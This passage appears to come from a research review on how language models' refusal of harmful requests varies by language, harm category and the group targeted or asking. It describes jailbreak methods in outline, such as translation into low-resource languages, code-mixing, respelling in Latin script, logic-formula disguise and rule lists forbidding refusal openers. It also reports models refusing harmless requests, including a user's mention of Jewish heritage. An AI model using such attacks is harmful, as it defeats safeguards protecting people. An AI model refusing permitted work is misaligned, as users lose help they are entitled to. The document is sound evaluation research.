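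That suggestion depends largely on the Zulu result, since the reduction in Guarani was as large as in the high-resource languages. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 240 requests per language, in which harmful answers in Zulu would have fallen from about 16 to 10. If the requests are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change in Zulu runs from a 71% reduction to a 38% increase. The interval for the two low-resource languages combined is a reduction of 48% to 83%, compared with 80% to 89% for the two high-resource languages. These intervals overlap slightly, and two languages can't represent all those with little training text.

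The columns also compare models that differ in more than adversarial training, because R2D2 starts from the base version of Mistral-7B, before any chat training. R2D2 also refused more harmless English requests, 10.6% compared with 2.0% for the original chat model. Zou and colleagues did not test harmless requests in the other languages, so nobody can calculate refusal selectivity in those languages. R2D2's low attack success in Thai might mean that it recognizes harmful requests in Thai, or that it often refuses Thai requests whether or not they are harmful.

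The circuit-breaker results for Llama-3-8B avoid the problem of different starting models. Average attack success fell from 25.7% to 3.5% in the high-resource languages (an 86% reduction), from 21.7% to 3.1% in the medium-resource ones (86%) and from 10.4% to 3.9% in the low-resource ones (62%). The reduction was again smaller in the low-resource languages. This time Guarani also contributed to the shortfall, ending with the highest attack success of the six languages, at 5.0%. However, circuit breakers are not adversarial training, and the result is limited by the same small sample of languages.

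The low starting rates are probably due in large part to incompetence. A model that barely understands Zulu can't give a useful harmful answer in it, and training can remove only harmful answers that the model was able to give. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small models that officially support only English were generally easier to attack in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, and warns against taking their low rates in languages such as Swahili at face value. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models that take images as well as text and found low attack success in several non-English languages alongside extremely low refusal rates, so the models were mostly failing to answer rather than refusing. Zou and colleagues report only attack success,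 so their table can't distinguish inability from refusal.

Poor translation can also hide a weakness. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested commercial chatbots in four languages spoken in Africa, first with automated translations and then with native speakers. In Zulu, the jailbreak success rate was 12.7 percentage points higher with native speakers. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise to better translation, though the speakers' resourcefulness may also have contributed. A fluent attacker might therefore exceed the 6.6% for Zulu in the original Mistral model.

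There seems to be no published test of an adversarially trained chatbot on anything like the 60 languages in which Neuwinger and colleagues measured ordinary safety fine-tuning. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested a safety prompt and an answer-filtering classifier in ten languages, but not adversarial training. Only one of the earlier defences they reviewed had been tried outside English. They also found that English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under one kind of jailbreak, so a proper test of adversarial training would have to combine translation with other attacks. *destroR* (2025) reports adversarial training in Bangla, but for older language-processing models, not for a chatbot's refusals.

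### The cost of breaching each kind of harm

Differences between kinds of harm are easier to study because no translation is needed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to breach a model. The success rate after ten attempts would be 100% both for a model that complies on the first attempt and for one that complies only on the tenth.

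Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests breached within $\lambda$ attempts, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation used per request up to that point. The compute to breach is

$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\bigl\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\bigr\},$$

the computation used when attacks have succeeded on half of the requests. They also calculate average efficiency, the success an attacker gains per unit of computation over the whole series of attempts. The totals include the model that judges each answer.

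Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Under an attack that wraps each request in ready-made templates, the average compute needed for a breach rose only from 21.2 trillion operations for Qwen3-4B to 24.5 trillion for SafeRL. But the safety-trained model's protection varied widely by category, and breaching harassment and bullying took about five times as much compute as breaching cybercrime. Each template attempt uses roughly the same amount of compute, so most of that difference must come from the number of attempts. On a second benchmark, the range was about threefold, with expert advice requiring the most compute and privacy the least.

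Safety training raised the attacker's average efficiency in the cybercrime and illegal activities categories. The paper's text also lists chemical and biological weapons and drugs, while a figure caption lists misinformation instead. The caption is probably wrong, because the text puts misinformation among the categories that improved most. On the second benchmark, the categories that got worse were privacy, government decision-making, fraud and malware.

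These figures come from one pair of models, with one small model judging the answers. Harassment, the most expensive category, is also the smallest, with 19 requests in the benchmark by Atil and colleagues' count, compared with 58 for illegal activities. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated every attack with ten random seeds, which reduces the noise from the attack but not from the small number of requests.

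Protection also depended on the type of attack. An attack that optimises meaningless strings of text succeeded within ten steps on 36% of requests to the original Qwen3-4B and 67% of requests to the safety-trained version. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning used attack prompts in natural language, while this attack finds strings unlike anything in that training. Similarly, the model that Hu and colleagues trained only on diffusion-written prompts resisted natural prompts but remained vulnerable to scrambled ones.

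Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that uneven training data may explain the differences between harm categories, citing a finding that safety datasets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. They did not test this, but an experiment by Zou and colleagues gives it some support. Zou and colleagues split their circuit-breaker data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3-8B on each and attacked all the models with requests from every category. The models resisted attacks best in the category they were trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, also protected the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category made less difference with Mistral-7B, so models are not always less protected against harms that their training data covers poorly.

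Even a defence trained on mixed data can protect unevenly. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to a model that reads images and attacked it with altered pictures. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on 86% to 100% of requests in each category. With it, the attack succeeded on 23% of illegal-activity requests, 18% of physical-harm requests and no hate-speech requests. This looks like the pattern on CIFAR-10, where the attack always worked before training and its success differed by class afterwards. But the test had only 133 requests in seven categories, and the percentages imply that just five were in the malware category, where no attacks succeeded against the defended model either.

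## How refusal of harmful requests varies by language

In 2023, an attacker could usually get past GPT-4's refusals by translating the request into a low-resource language. Yong and colleagues reported that this worked 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

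Marx and Dunaiski tested commercial chatbots in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and concluded that simply translating a harmful request is no longer an effective way to get past the chatbots' refusals. Spreading the request over several turns of conversation still worked, but better in English (53% to 84% success, depending on the chatbot) than in Zulu (22% to 58%). They attributed the difference to poor machine translation. In more recent tests, the size of the language gap depends heavily on the model, and in some models English is among the languages with weaker refusals.

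### Matched requests in 60 languages

To measure this gap, Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages. Language models with good safety training often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers first had a model replace the words that made a request harmful with a labelled blank, such as "illicit substance". The model then translated the rest of the sentence, which was now harmless, and filled the blank in the new language. A second model checked the results.

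The same template can then produce three kinds of request. Filling the blank with something dangerous gives a translated attack, and filling it with something safe gives a harmless control with nearly the same wording. The third kind uses a local detail, such as an extremist group or historical event from the country concerned. A model compiled the list of these details for each language.

The main test starts from 200 direct requests in the existing HarmBench safety benchmark. Each request has up to 15 harmful variants per language, made from three phrasings whose blanks are each filled in five ways. The table shows attack success rates for eight open models, followed by over-refusal averaged across languages.

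| Model | Original English (%) | English templates (%) | Translated (%) | Local details (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
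| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

Olmo has the clearest gap. It answered none of the original English requests harmfully but 13.7% of the translated ones, so a developer who tested it only on the originals would have missed the problem. Qwen3.5-27B averaged below 1% harmful answers in every version while refusing few harmless requests, so a model can be safe in many languages without refusing indiscriminately.

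GPT-OSS-20B was about as safe as Qwen, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Some of the "harmless" labels are doubtful, but Qwen refused only 3.5% of the same prompts, so bad labels cannot explain most of the difference. In the test on harmful requests, the judge came from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B and may have been lenient towards it.

Llama-3.3-70B was most vulnerable in English on average, with an attack success rate of 13.0% on the original English requests and 5.3% on the translations. About two-thirds of that difference came from rewriting the requests as templates rather than from translating them, since the rate was already down to 8.0% on the English version of the templates.

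### Some languages get fewer refusals of every kind

Averages across 59 translated languages hide large differences. Llama's attack success was below 1% in Dutch, Spanish and Swedish, but above its 13.0% rate for the original English requests in Bengali, Japanese, Nepali and Yoruba. Rates for harmless requests help explain why:

| Model and language | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
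|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Dutch | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Swedish | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Japanese | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Yoruba | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, French | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, Greek | 24.4 | 1.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Chinese | 0.1 | 41.0 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Yoruba | 15.5 | 3.1 |

In these examples, the model refuses more harmless requests in the languages where it also refuses more harmful ones. Llama refuses more harmful requests in Dutch than in Yoruba, but it also refuses more harmless ones, including more than a quarter of those in Dutch. Better recognition of harm therefore can't be the only reason it refuses more in Dutch.

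Apertus-v1.5-8B had an average attack success rate of 1.9%, nearly as low as Qwen's, but its rate was 11.1% in Hausa, 9.0% in Zulu and 8.4% in Swahili. The failures concentrated in African languages barely affect the average because most of the languages in it are European.

Incompetence may explain some low rates, such as Olmo's 7.8% attack success in Amharic, against 23.0% in Lithuanian.

### What local details added

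Adding local details lowered average attack success for most models but raised it for Apertus-8B. Part of the drop may be a selection effect, because a judge found a suitable local detail for only about 27% of the HarmBench templates, and models may refuse those requests more readily even without the local details.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested Apertus-8B and Olmo in twelve languages, using three versions of the same underlying requests: one with generic details, one with local details in the same sentence, and one with local details in a sentence reworded to fit them. Local details made little difference to how often the attacks worked. In that order, the success rates were 11.2%, 13.1% and 13.9% for Apertus-8B, and 14.0%, 13.3% and 14.4% for Olmo.

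Local details made more difference to which attacks worked. Of the requests that succeeded with either generic or local details, only 40% to 45% succeeded with both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local details expose failures that translation alone misses. That is plausible, but two sets of generic details might also overlap only partly, since changing any detail can turn a refusal into an answer. Comparing two generic sets would show how much of the effect is cultural.

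The effect was much larger in a few places. In Hausa, Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 11.1% of translated requests and 38.6% of requests with local details. The two figures again come from different mixes of requests, but the difference is large enough that translated tests look inadequate for Hausa.

### Jailbreaks can change the order of languages

A language in which models refuse plain harmful requests may be less safe when the requests use a jailbreak. Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages with plain requests and two jailbreaks. One jailbreak turns the request into a logical formula and presents it as an exercise in formal semantics. The other gives the model a list of rules, such as never starting a reply with "I" or "Sorry", and adds a string of text that makes a compliant answer more likely. They did not optimise either attack for individual languages.

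One study concludes that high-resource languages are safer under plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The rates of unsafe answers on HarmBench in English and Bengali show in which cases this holds.

| Model | Plain, English / Bengali (%) | Logic, English / Bengali (%) | Rules, English / Bengali (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 / 54.0 | 74.0 / 30.5 | 94.5 / 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 / 44.5 | 80.0 / 50.5 | 99.0 / 85.5 |
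| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 / 15.5 | 59.5 / 55.5 | 99.5 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 / 38.0 | 66.5 / 44.5 | 47.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 / 8.0 | 61.0 / 63.0 | 15.0 / 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 / 1.5 | 6.0 / 8.5 | 0.0 / 13.0 |

The three smallest models fit the conclusion, since they were safer in English with plain requests but safer in Bengali with either jailbreak. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand the jailbreaks better in languages they know well. The logic jailbreak even lowered Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate in Bengali from 54.0% to 30.5%, presumably because the model could follow a plain Bengali request but not one disguised as logic.

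The conclusion fits the stronger models less well. The rules attack was far more successful in Bengali than in English on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Under the same attack, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave them to 47.5% of the requests in Swahili, 45.0% in Chinese and 44.0% in Turkish. Chinese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of text does not fully explain the differences.

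Translation also made jailbreaks more effective on several models in MSafeTemp's second test, which uses 500 WildGuardMix requests, nearly all written as jailbreaks, in 44 languages. Attacks on Olmo, Gemma and the two older Apertus models succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often in translation as in English. On Gemma, the success rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation, although translation had slightly lowered it for the direct requests. Llama-3.3-70B still did worse in English, where 6.7% of attacks succeeded, than in translation, where 5.6% did.

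Jailbreaks can also make a model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests much less safe in every language. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests with local details inside ready-made jailbreak prompts, average attack success on Apertus-v1.5-8B rose from 1.8% to 24.6%. Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 0.1%, but it refused 31.1% of harmless requests presented the same way, so it was much less selective than it had been with plain requests.

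### Mixed languages and changed scripts

People who speak several languages often mix them, and many type their own language in Latin letters. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested whether such habits affect refusals. They took 385 harmful requests, grouped 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of available text, and altered the requests in four ways:

- They translated the whole request.
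- They translated only the words that made it harmful and left the rest in English, which imitates language mixing.
- They translated it and then respelled it in another script, usually Latin.
- They translated it, translated it back into English and translated it again, to produce the slightly odd phrasing typical of machine translation.

Plain translation of the requests again led to higher attack success in the bottom language tier than in the top. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success averaged about 8% in the top tier, which includes English and Chinese, and nearly 80% in the bottom tier, which includes Yoruba and Zulu. The bottom-tier averages were about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B.

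Refusal fell sharply between the second and third tiers. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and alteration in the second tier, which includes Arabic and Korean, but in only 31% of those in the third, which includes Turkish and Swahili. Qwen fell from 88% to 50%, and Aya from 75% to 31%. Each of these tiers has only four languages, so one unusual language can shift the figures a good deal, and refusal in Swahili was unusually weak in all three models.

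The success rate of language-mixing attacks varied less by tier. Translating only the harmful words into Zulu succeeded 85% of the time on Llama and 62% on Aya. An attacker needs to translate only a few words, and people who mix languages may trigger the same weakness unintentionally.

Changing the script had the largest effect on languages that don't normally use Latin letters. Korean requests respelled in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time on Llama and 98% on Aya, and Chinese ones succeeded 97% of the time on Llama.

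All these rates are probably too high as measures of harm, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. They discarded garbled answers, but a fluent reply to a misunderstood question would still have counted, and Chinese written without characters or tones is easy to misunderstand. Atil and colleagues counted only harmful answers. They gave the same Llama model plain requests from the same benchmark and never found a rate above 52%, though they tested a different set of languages.

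Some of the low rates are suspicious too. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so respelling it in Latin letters should change little, but Qwen's attack success in Yoruba was 75% after translation and 0% after respelling. That drop looks more like a fault in how the text was processed or scored than protection. Under plain translation, attack success rose from high- to low-resource languages, which fits other studies of models of this age. The script results need to be repeated with a judge that checks whether the answer is harmful.

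### Current models

Among the open models in MSafeTemp, Olmo-3.1-32B and the two older Apertus models clearly still have a gap between English and other languages. Apertus-v1.5-8B has a gap in several African languages, and Gemma-4-31B has a small one for jailbreak-style requests. Llama-3.3-70B's results vary by language but are not consistently worse outside English. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B have almost no gap in attack success.

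Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview also suggest little difference between widely used languages. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the model's safety evaluations, says the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that break Anthropic's rules overall, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Results varied much more by type of harm, and the model failed on over a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances.

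None of those seven languages is in Minionese's bottom tier, and only Hindi is in the third, where refusals dropped sharply in older models. The result therefore doesn't show how well Mythos Preview protects speakers of Yoruba or Zulu. It also doesn't cover later versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

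The evidence on Google's commercial models in low-resource languages is thin and concerns an older system. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The test had only 14 requests per language. The difference between English and Igala, roughly 13 refusals against 5, is too large to put down to chance. The four African languages differ from one another by only one to three refusals, so their order could be due to chance.

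### The shortage of safety data outside English

The usual explanation for the gap is that developers do most refusal training in English, and there is strong evidence that safety data is concentrated in English. Lemofouet and colleagues found that most alignment methods and tests were designed for high-resource languages, especially English, and that low-resource languages often lack the large labelled data sets and human feedback those methods need. They also cite a 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, which found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research.

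Coverage is especially poor for African languages. The review names only three benchmarks devoted to them, one of which, *LSR*, has 14 requests per language. The review may have missed some local work because it considered only studies published in English. Its summaries also need checking, since it cites Atil and colleagues as finding that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks, when they reported the opposite.

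The missing data is hard to produce. Native speakers with the right expertise are expensive to recruit. Machine translation is cheaper, but it carries over English examples of harm.

A lack of data could weaken protection in two ways. A model may have read too little of a language, such as Yoruba, to understand the request, or it may read a language well, such as Greek, but have seen too few examples of refusals in it. Atil and colleagues found that the worse models performed in a language on ordinary tests, the more often they gave unsafe answers to plain requests in it (a rank correlation of −0.70). But languages with little ordinary text usually have little safety data too, so this correlation cannot separate the two causes.

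Olmo's results suggest that being able to write a language is not enough for a model to refuse harmful requests in it. Olmo gave harmful answers to about a quarter of requests in Greek and Latvian, which it could not have done without writing those languages reasonably well. Adding safety data in many languages sharply reduced attack success in a smaller Olmo model, so missing safety data was probably part of the problem.

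The amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how safely a model responds in it. Attacks on Olmo succeeded 4.8% of the time in Galician and 6.7% in Catalan, against 24.4% in Greek and 21.9% in Hungarian, which have far more speakers than Galician. Galician and Catalan are closely related to Spanish, where the rate was 2.5%. Refusals may carry over more easily between similar languages, in which case safety data in one language could also reduce attack success in related ones. This pattern comes from only one model, but if it holds for others, it would help developers decide which languages to collect safety data for first.

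Adapting a model to a neglected language can also make the model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on a new language weakened safety even when all the new text was harmless. A team that fine-tunes a chatbot to improve its Hausa may therefore have to repeat the chatbot's safety training.

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still be unsafe for its users. In MSafeTemp, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.5% of the translated requests in Hausa. But the review also describes work by Inuwa-Dutse in which the same model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for humans. Users in such cases are asking ordinary questions, not making harmful requests, and a model needs accurate local knowledge to answer them safely.

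## How protection varies with the people attacked and the people asking

How safely a model responds can depend on whom a request attacks and who is asking, as well as on the language of the request. For example, a model may refuse to write abuse about one community but write it about another, or answer one user but deflect the same request from someone else. There is good evidence that models protect the targets of abuse unequally, though the evidence on disabled people is weaker than the headline findings suggest. The evidence about users is thinner and varies from model to model.

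### Jailbreaks against 16 groups

Brito and colleagues' MiJaBench test contains 43,961 jailbreak prompts targeting 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese. Each prompt began as a hateful statement about a group. A language model then combined the statement with an invented setting and one of four jailbreak strategies. One prompt is a request for a field report on intelligent coral, followed by an argument that short stature limits human intellect in a similar way. Brito and colleagues told the model to present the prejudice as an established fact, because chatbots tended to answer open questions about a group with a polite correction.

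The 14 chatbots were Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in four sizes each, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

Protection differed between groups by up to 42 percentage points. The largest model in each open family repelled attacks on Black people at a rate at least 15 points above average, and attacks on people with physical disabilities at a rate 7 to 20 points below average. Models also protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, though both are frequent targets of xenophobia. Brito and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised which groups to defend, mostly those prominent in American public debate, rather than learned to recognise abuse in general.

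Seven groups appear in both languages. The table shows how far each group's protection lay from the average in that language.

| Group attacked | English (points) | Portuguese (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

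The averages cover different sets of groups, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Comparing the same two groups in both languages avoids that problem. The gap between Black people and disabled people was 20.3 points in English and 9.0 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learned the imbalance from English text and show it less strongly in a language in which they perform less well. The Portuguese prompts also came from a different collection of hate speech, which could explain some of the difference.

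Chance cannot explain gaps of this size, because the margin of error for one group and one model was typically about 2 points. A more serious problem is that the prompts may not be comparable across groups. Brito and colleagues describe the attacks as identical except for the target, but each group's prompts started from its own 2,000 hateful statements. One English statement claims that Asians are usually short, while another claims that all Muslims learn to hate all non-Muslims. A model might go along with the milder claim more readily, whichever group it was about. If the statements about disabled people are milder or vaguer on average, some of the measured gap is due to the statements rather than the target. Using the same number of prompts and the same jailbreak strategies for every group does not remove this difference.

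### Does the gap grow with model size?

Brito and colleagues also claim that larger models protect groups less equally. In their clearest example, Qwen-3, the average share of attacks repelled rose from 2% in the version with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% in the version with 32 billion, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

Some of that increase was a floor effect. When a model repels only 2% of attacks on average, no group can be more than 2 points below the average, so a fair comparison has to allow for this limit.

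A simple way to do so is to divide the standard deviation by the average. This relative spread still rose, from about 0.2 to 0.39. A stricter check uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an attack fails divided by the chance that it succeeds. If a larger model multiplied the odds of resisting by the same factor for every group, the spread in log-odds would not change. For an average share $p$, that spread is approximately

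$$\text{SD in log-odds} \approx \frac{\text{SD of the shares}}{p\,(1-p)}.$$

The table applies both measures to four of the models.

| Model | Average repelled | SD across groups | SD ÷ average | SD in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 16% | 6.2 points | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24% | 9.5 points | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 5.9 points | 0.16 | 0.26 |

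If the spread in log-odds had stayed constant, Qwen-3's standard deviation would have risen from 0.4 points to about 2.7. The measured value was 6.2, so the gap in the Qwen-3 family widened by more than the floor effect would produce. The published figures for the smallest model are heavily rounded, but sampling noise probably accounts for much of its 0.4 points, so the true increase may be even larger.

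The share of attacks repelled rose from about 2% for every group in the smallest model to 31% for Black people, 8% for people with physical disabilities and 7% for people with mental disabilities. The gap between groups widened because some gained much more protection than others, not because disabled people lost any. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, stronger adversarial training reduced protection for the cat class.

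Llama-3.2-1B is good evidence that size does not determine how well or how evenly a model resists attacks on different groups. It has about one billion parameters, yet it repelled more attacks than Qwen-3-32B, Gemma-3-27B or GPT-4o mini, and its relative spread was less than half that of the two large open models. Disparity did tend to rise with size within each of the three open families, including Llama. But each family has only four sizes, and the Llama models come from three different releases, so changes in training could explain some of the trend. Brito and colleagues blame the way developers align large models, and their preference-training experiment suggests that even a small model can learn to protect a group absent from the new training data.

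### Changing only the name of the group

A cleaner test keeps the request fixed and changes only the group it targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 malicious requests that could be aimed at any group, such as a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of education. They inserted each of 41 group names into every request and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B.

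Models refused most often when the target was a group with a history of discrimination. Across the three models, refusal rates were highest when the targets were transgender men and women among genders, Mexicans among nationalities, and Jews among religions, with Muslims close behind. Rates were lowest for men and women, for Americans, Canadians and French people, and for Taoists. Among sexual orientations, every model refused least often when the targets were heterosexual people. The one exception to this pattern of unequal refusals was GPT-4o on gender, where the differences were small enough to be due to chance ($p = 0.087$).

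When Khorramrouz and Levy paired a rarely refused nationality or religion with a transgender identity, the refusal rate was often much higher than for that nationality or religion alone. In general, the models refused requests that combined a protected and an unprotected identity about as often as requests that named only the protected one. This would be expected if a single word in the request can trigger a refusal.

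The rest of each request stayed the same, so milder wording cannot explain these differences. The same sentence can still be more harmful about one group than another, and the experiment did not measure severity. A policy of refusing malicious requests would cover every version, even though a developer might defend a model that refuses slurs on a persecuted minority more firmly than slurs on Canadians.

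Khorramrouz and Levy did not include disabled people, but Al Hasan and Biswas did in their audit. They conclude that models are substantially more vulnerable to attacks on people with disabilities, though their detailed figures do not support this for most models. The audit used prompts from ToxiGen, which also supplied the English statements for MiJaBench, but sent them without a jailbreak. Airavata, a model built for Indian users, responded harmfully to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, by far its worst result for any group. No other model clearly did worst on a disability group. Without Airavata, the models' harmful response rates average 0.36% for mental disability, 0.28% for physical disability and 0.35% for Black people. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave fewer harmful responses about the two disability groups than about any other group.

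The audit is compatible with MiJaBench because most of the audited models gave harmful responses to fewer than 1% of the toxic ToxiGen prompts, which leaves hardly any room for groups to differ, whereas MiJaBench's jailbreaks usually succeed. But the audit leaves MiJaBench, whose prompts are not matched, as the main evidence that disabled people are less protected. Running the matched templates with disability groups added would be an inexpensive check.

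The results of the two studies that found large differences are more consistent on which groups are protected well. Muslims and Mexicans were better protected than average in both, as were transgender people in one and LGBTQIA+ people in the other. However, most of the MiJaBench models protected Chinese people poorly, while Chinese was among the nationalities for which GPT-4o refused most often.

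### When mentioning a group is enough

Frequent refusals can also mean that a model avoids discussing a group altogether. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who wrote of being proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

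Refusing more harmless prompts about a group does not necessarily protect that group better. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses to toxic prompts about Jewish people was 0.19%, one of its highest. That is only about 19 responses, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that the extra refusals improved protection. MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether a similar tendency to refuse explains some of the protection it records for Black people.

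Some of these refusals obstruct people who are trying to reduce abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful text without the hate, as a moderator might. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in the ParaDetox collection and 32.5% of those in HateXplain, which names social groups far more often. The study suggests that the names made the models overestimate the harm. This is likely, but the two collections could also differ in how extreme the hate is. Replacing one group's name with another in the same text would separate the two explanations.

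### What users reveal about themselves

Naming a group can affect a model's response even when the group is the user's own. Haq and Saldías gave models about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a short one-sentence response. In some versions, the user began by stating a race or nationality and saying he was a male sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity, and only the dialect of the instruction changed, from standard American English to African American English or Singaporean English.

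The table shows how often Gemma-3-12B evaded the task, usually with a request for the full prompt. It omits the few outright refusals, and Qwen-3-VL-8B, which always answered.

| How the user appeared to Gemma-3 | Evasions (of 2,201) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 630 | 28.6% |
| Said he was white | 440 | 20.0% |
| Said he was Singaporean | 408 | 18.5% |
| Used African American English, no stated identity | 116 | 5.3% |
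| Used standard American English, no stated identity | 95 | 4.3% |
| Used Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 | 0.7% |

The 8.6-point gap between users who said they were Black and users who said they were white is reliable for Gemma-3, because the prompts differed by a single word and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The model also evaded far more often when users said they were white than when they didn't describe themselves. Any personal introduction may have led it to treat the task as the start of a conversation and ask for more. Haq and Saldías did not test an introduction that left out race, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.3% to 20.0% was due to race.

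The researchers interpret the lower rates without a stated identity as a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past filters that react to explicit labels. The table does not support this for African American English. Compared with standard English and no stated identity, which is the fair baseline, African American English had slightly more evasions, by a margin that could easily be chance. Evasions fell because the user stopped stating an identity. Singaporean English did have a lower rate than the baseline. But the researchers used only one instruction per dialect, which they drafted with the help of a language model instead of taking it from native speakers. The particular wording of the Singaporean instruction might have made the task clearer.

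### Better service or weaker protection?

Whether fewer evasions are good depends on the request. The task here was to complete fragments such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", which does no obvious harm, so fewer evasions mean better service. A Black user who has told the chatbot his race gets more evasions, and he may never learn why if the chatbot stores his race in its memory.

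Haq and Saldías worry that users who reveal their identity only through dialect also lose some protection, because the answers they get are less sanitised. Answers to users who didn't state an identity scored 0.023 higher than answers to those who did on a 0-to-1 scale of how negatively a text portrays people, after subtracting the original Wikipedia passage's score. They were also slightly closer in meaning to that passage. Both effects are small, and a more negative sentence about a politician convicted of fraud may be more accurate. Refusing fewer harmful requests in African American English would weaken protection, but the experiment included only harmless requests.

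*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both harmful and harmless tasks to carry out as agents. The tasks came with no biography of the user, a short biography, or a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. Adding a biography made most models refuse more harmful tasks, but it also made several refuse more harmless ones, especially when it included the disclosure. The models seem to have become more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm. When the harmful tasks came with a jailbreak, the biography sometimes raised refusals but was not a reliable defence. With no biography, Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so the choice of model can matter more to a user than anything in the biography.

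Other researchers have also found that how users describe themselves can change the answers they get. Haq and Saldías describe experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-8B withheld information more often from users who seemed less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

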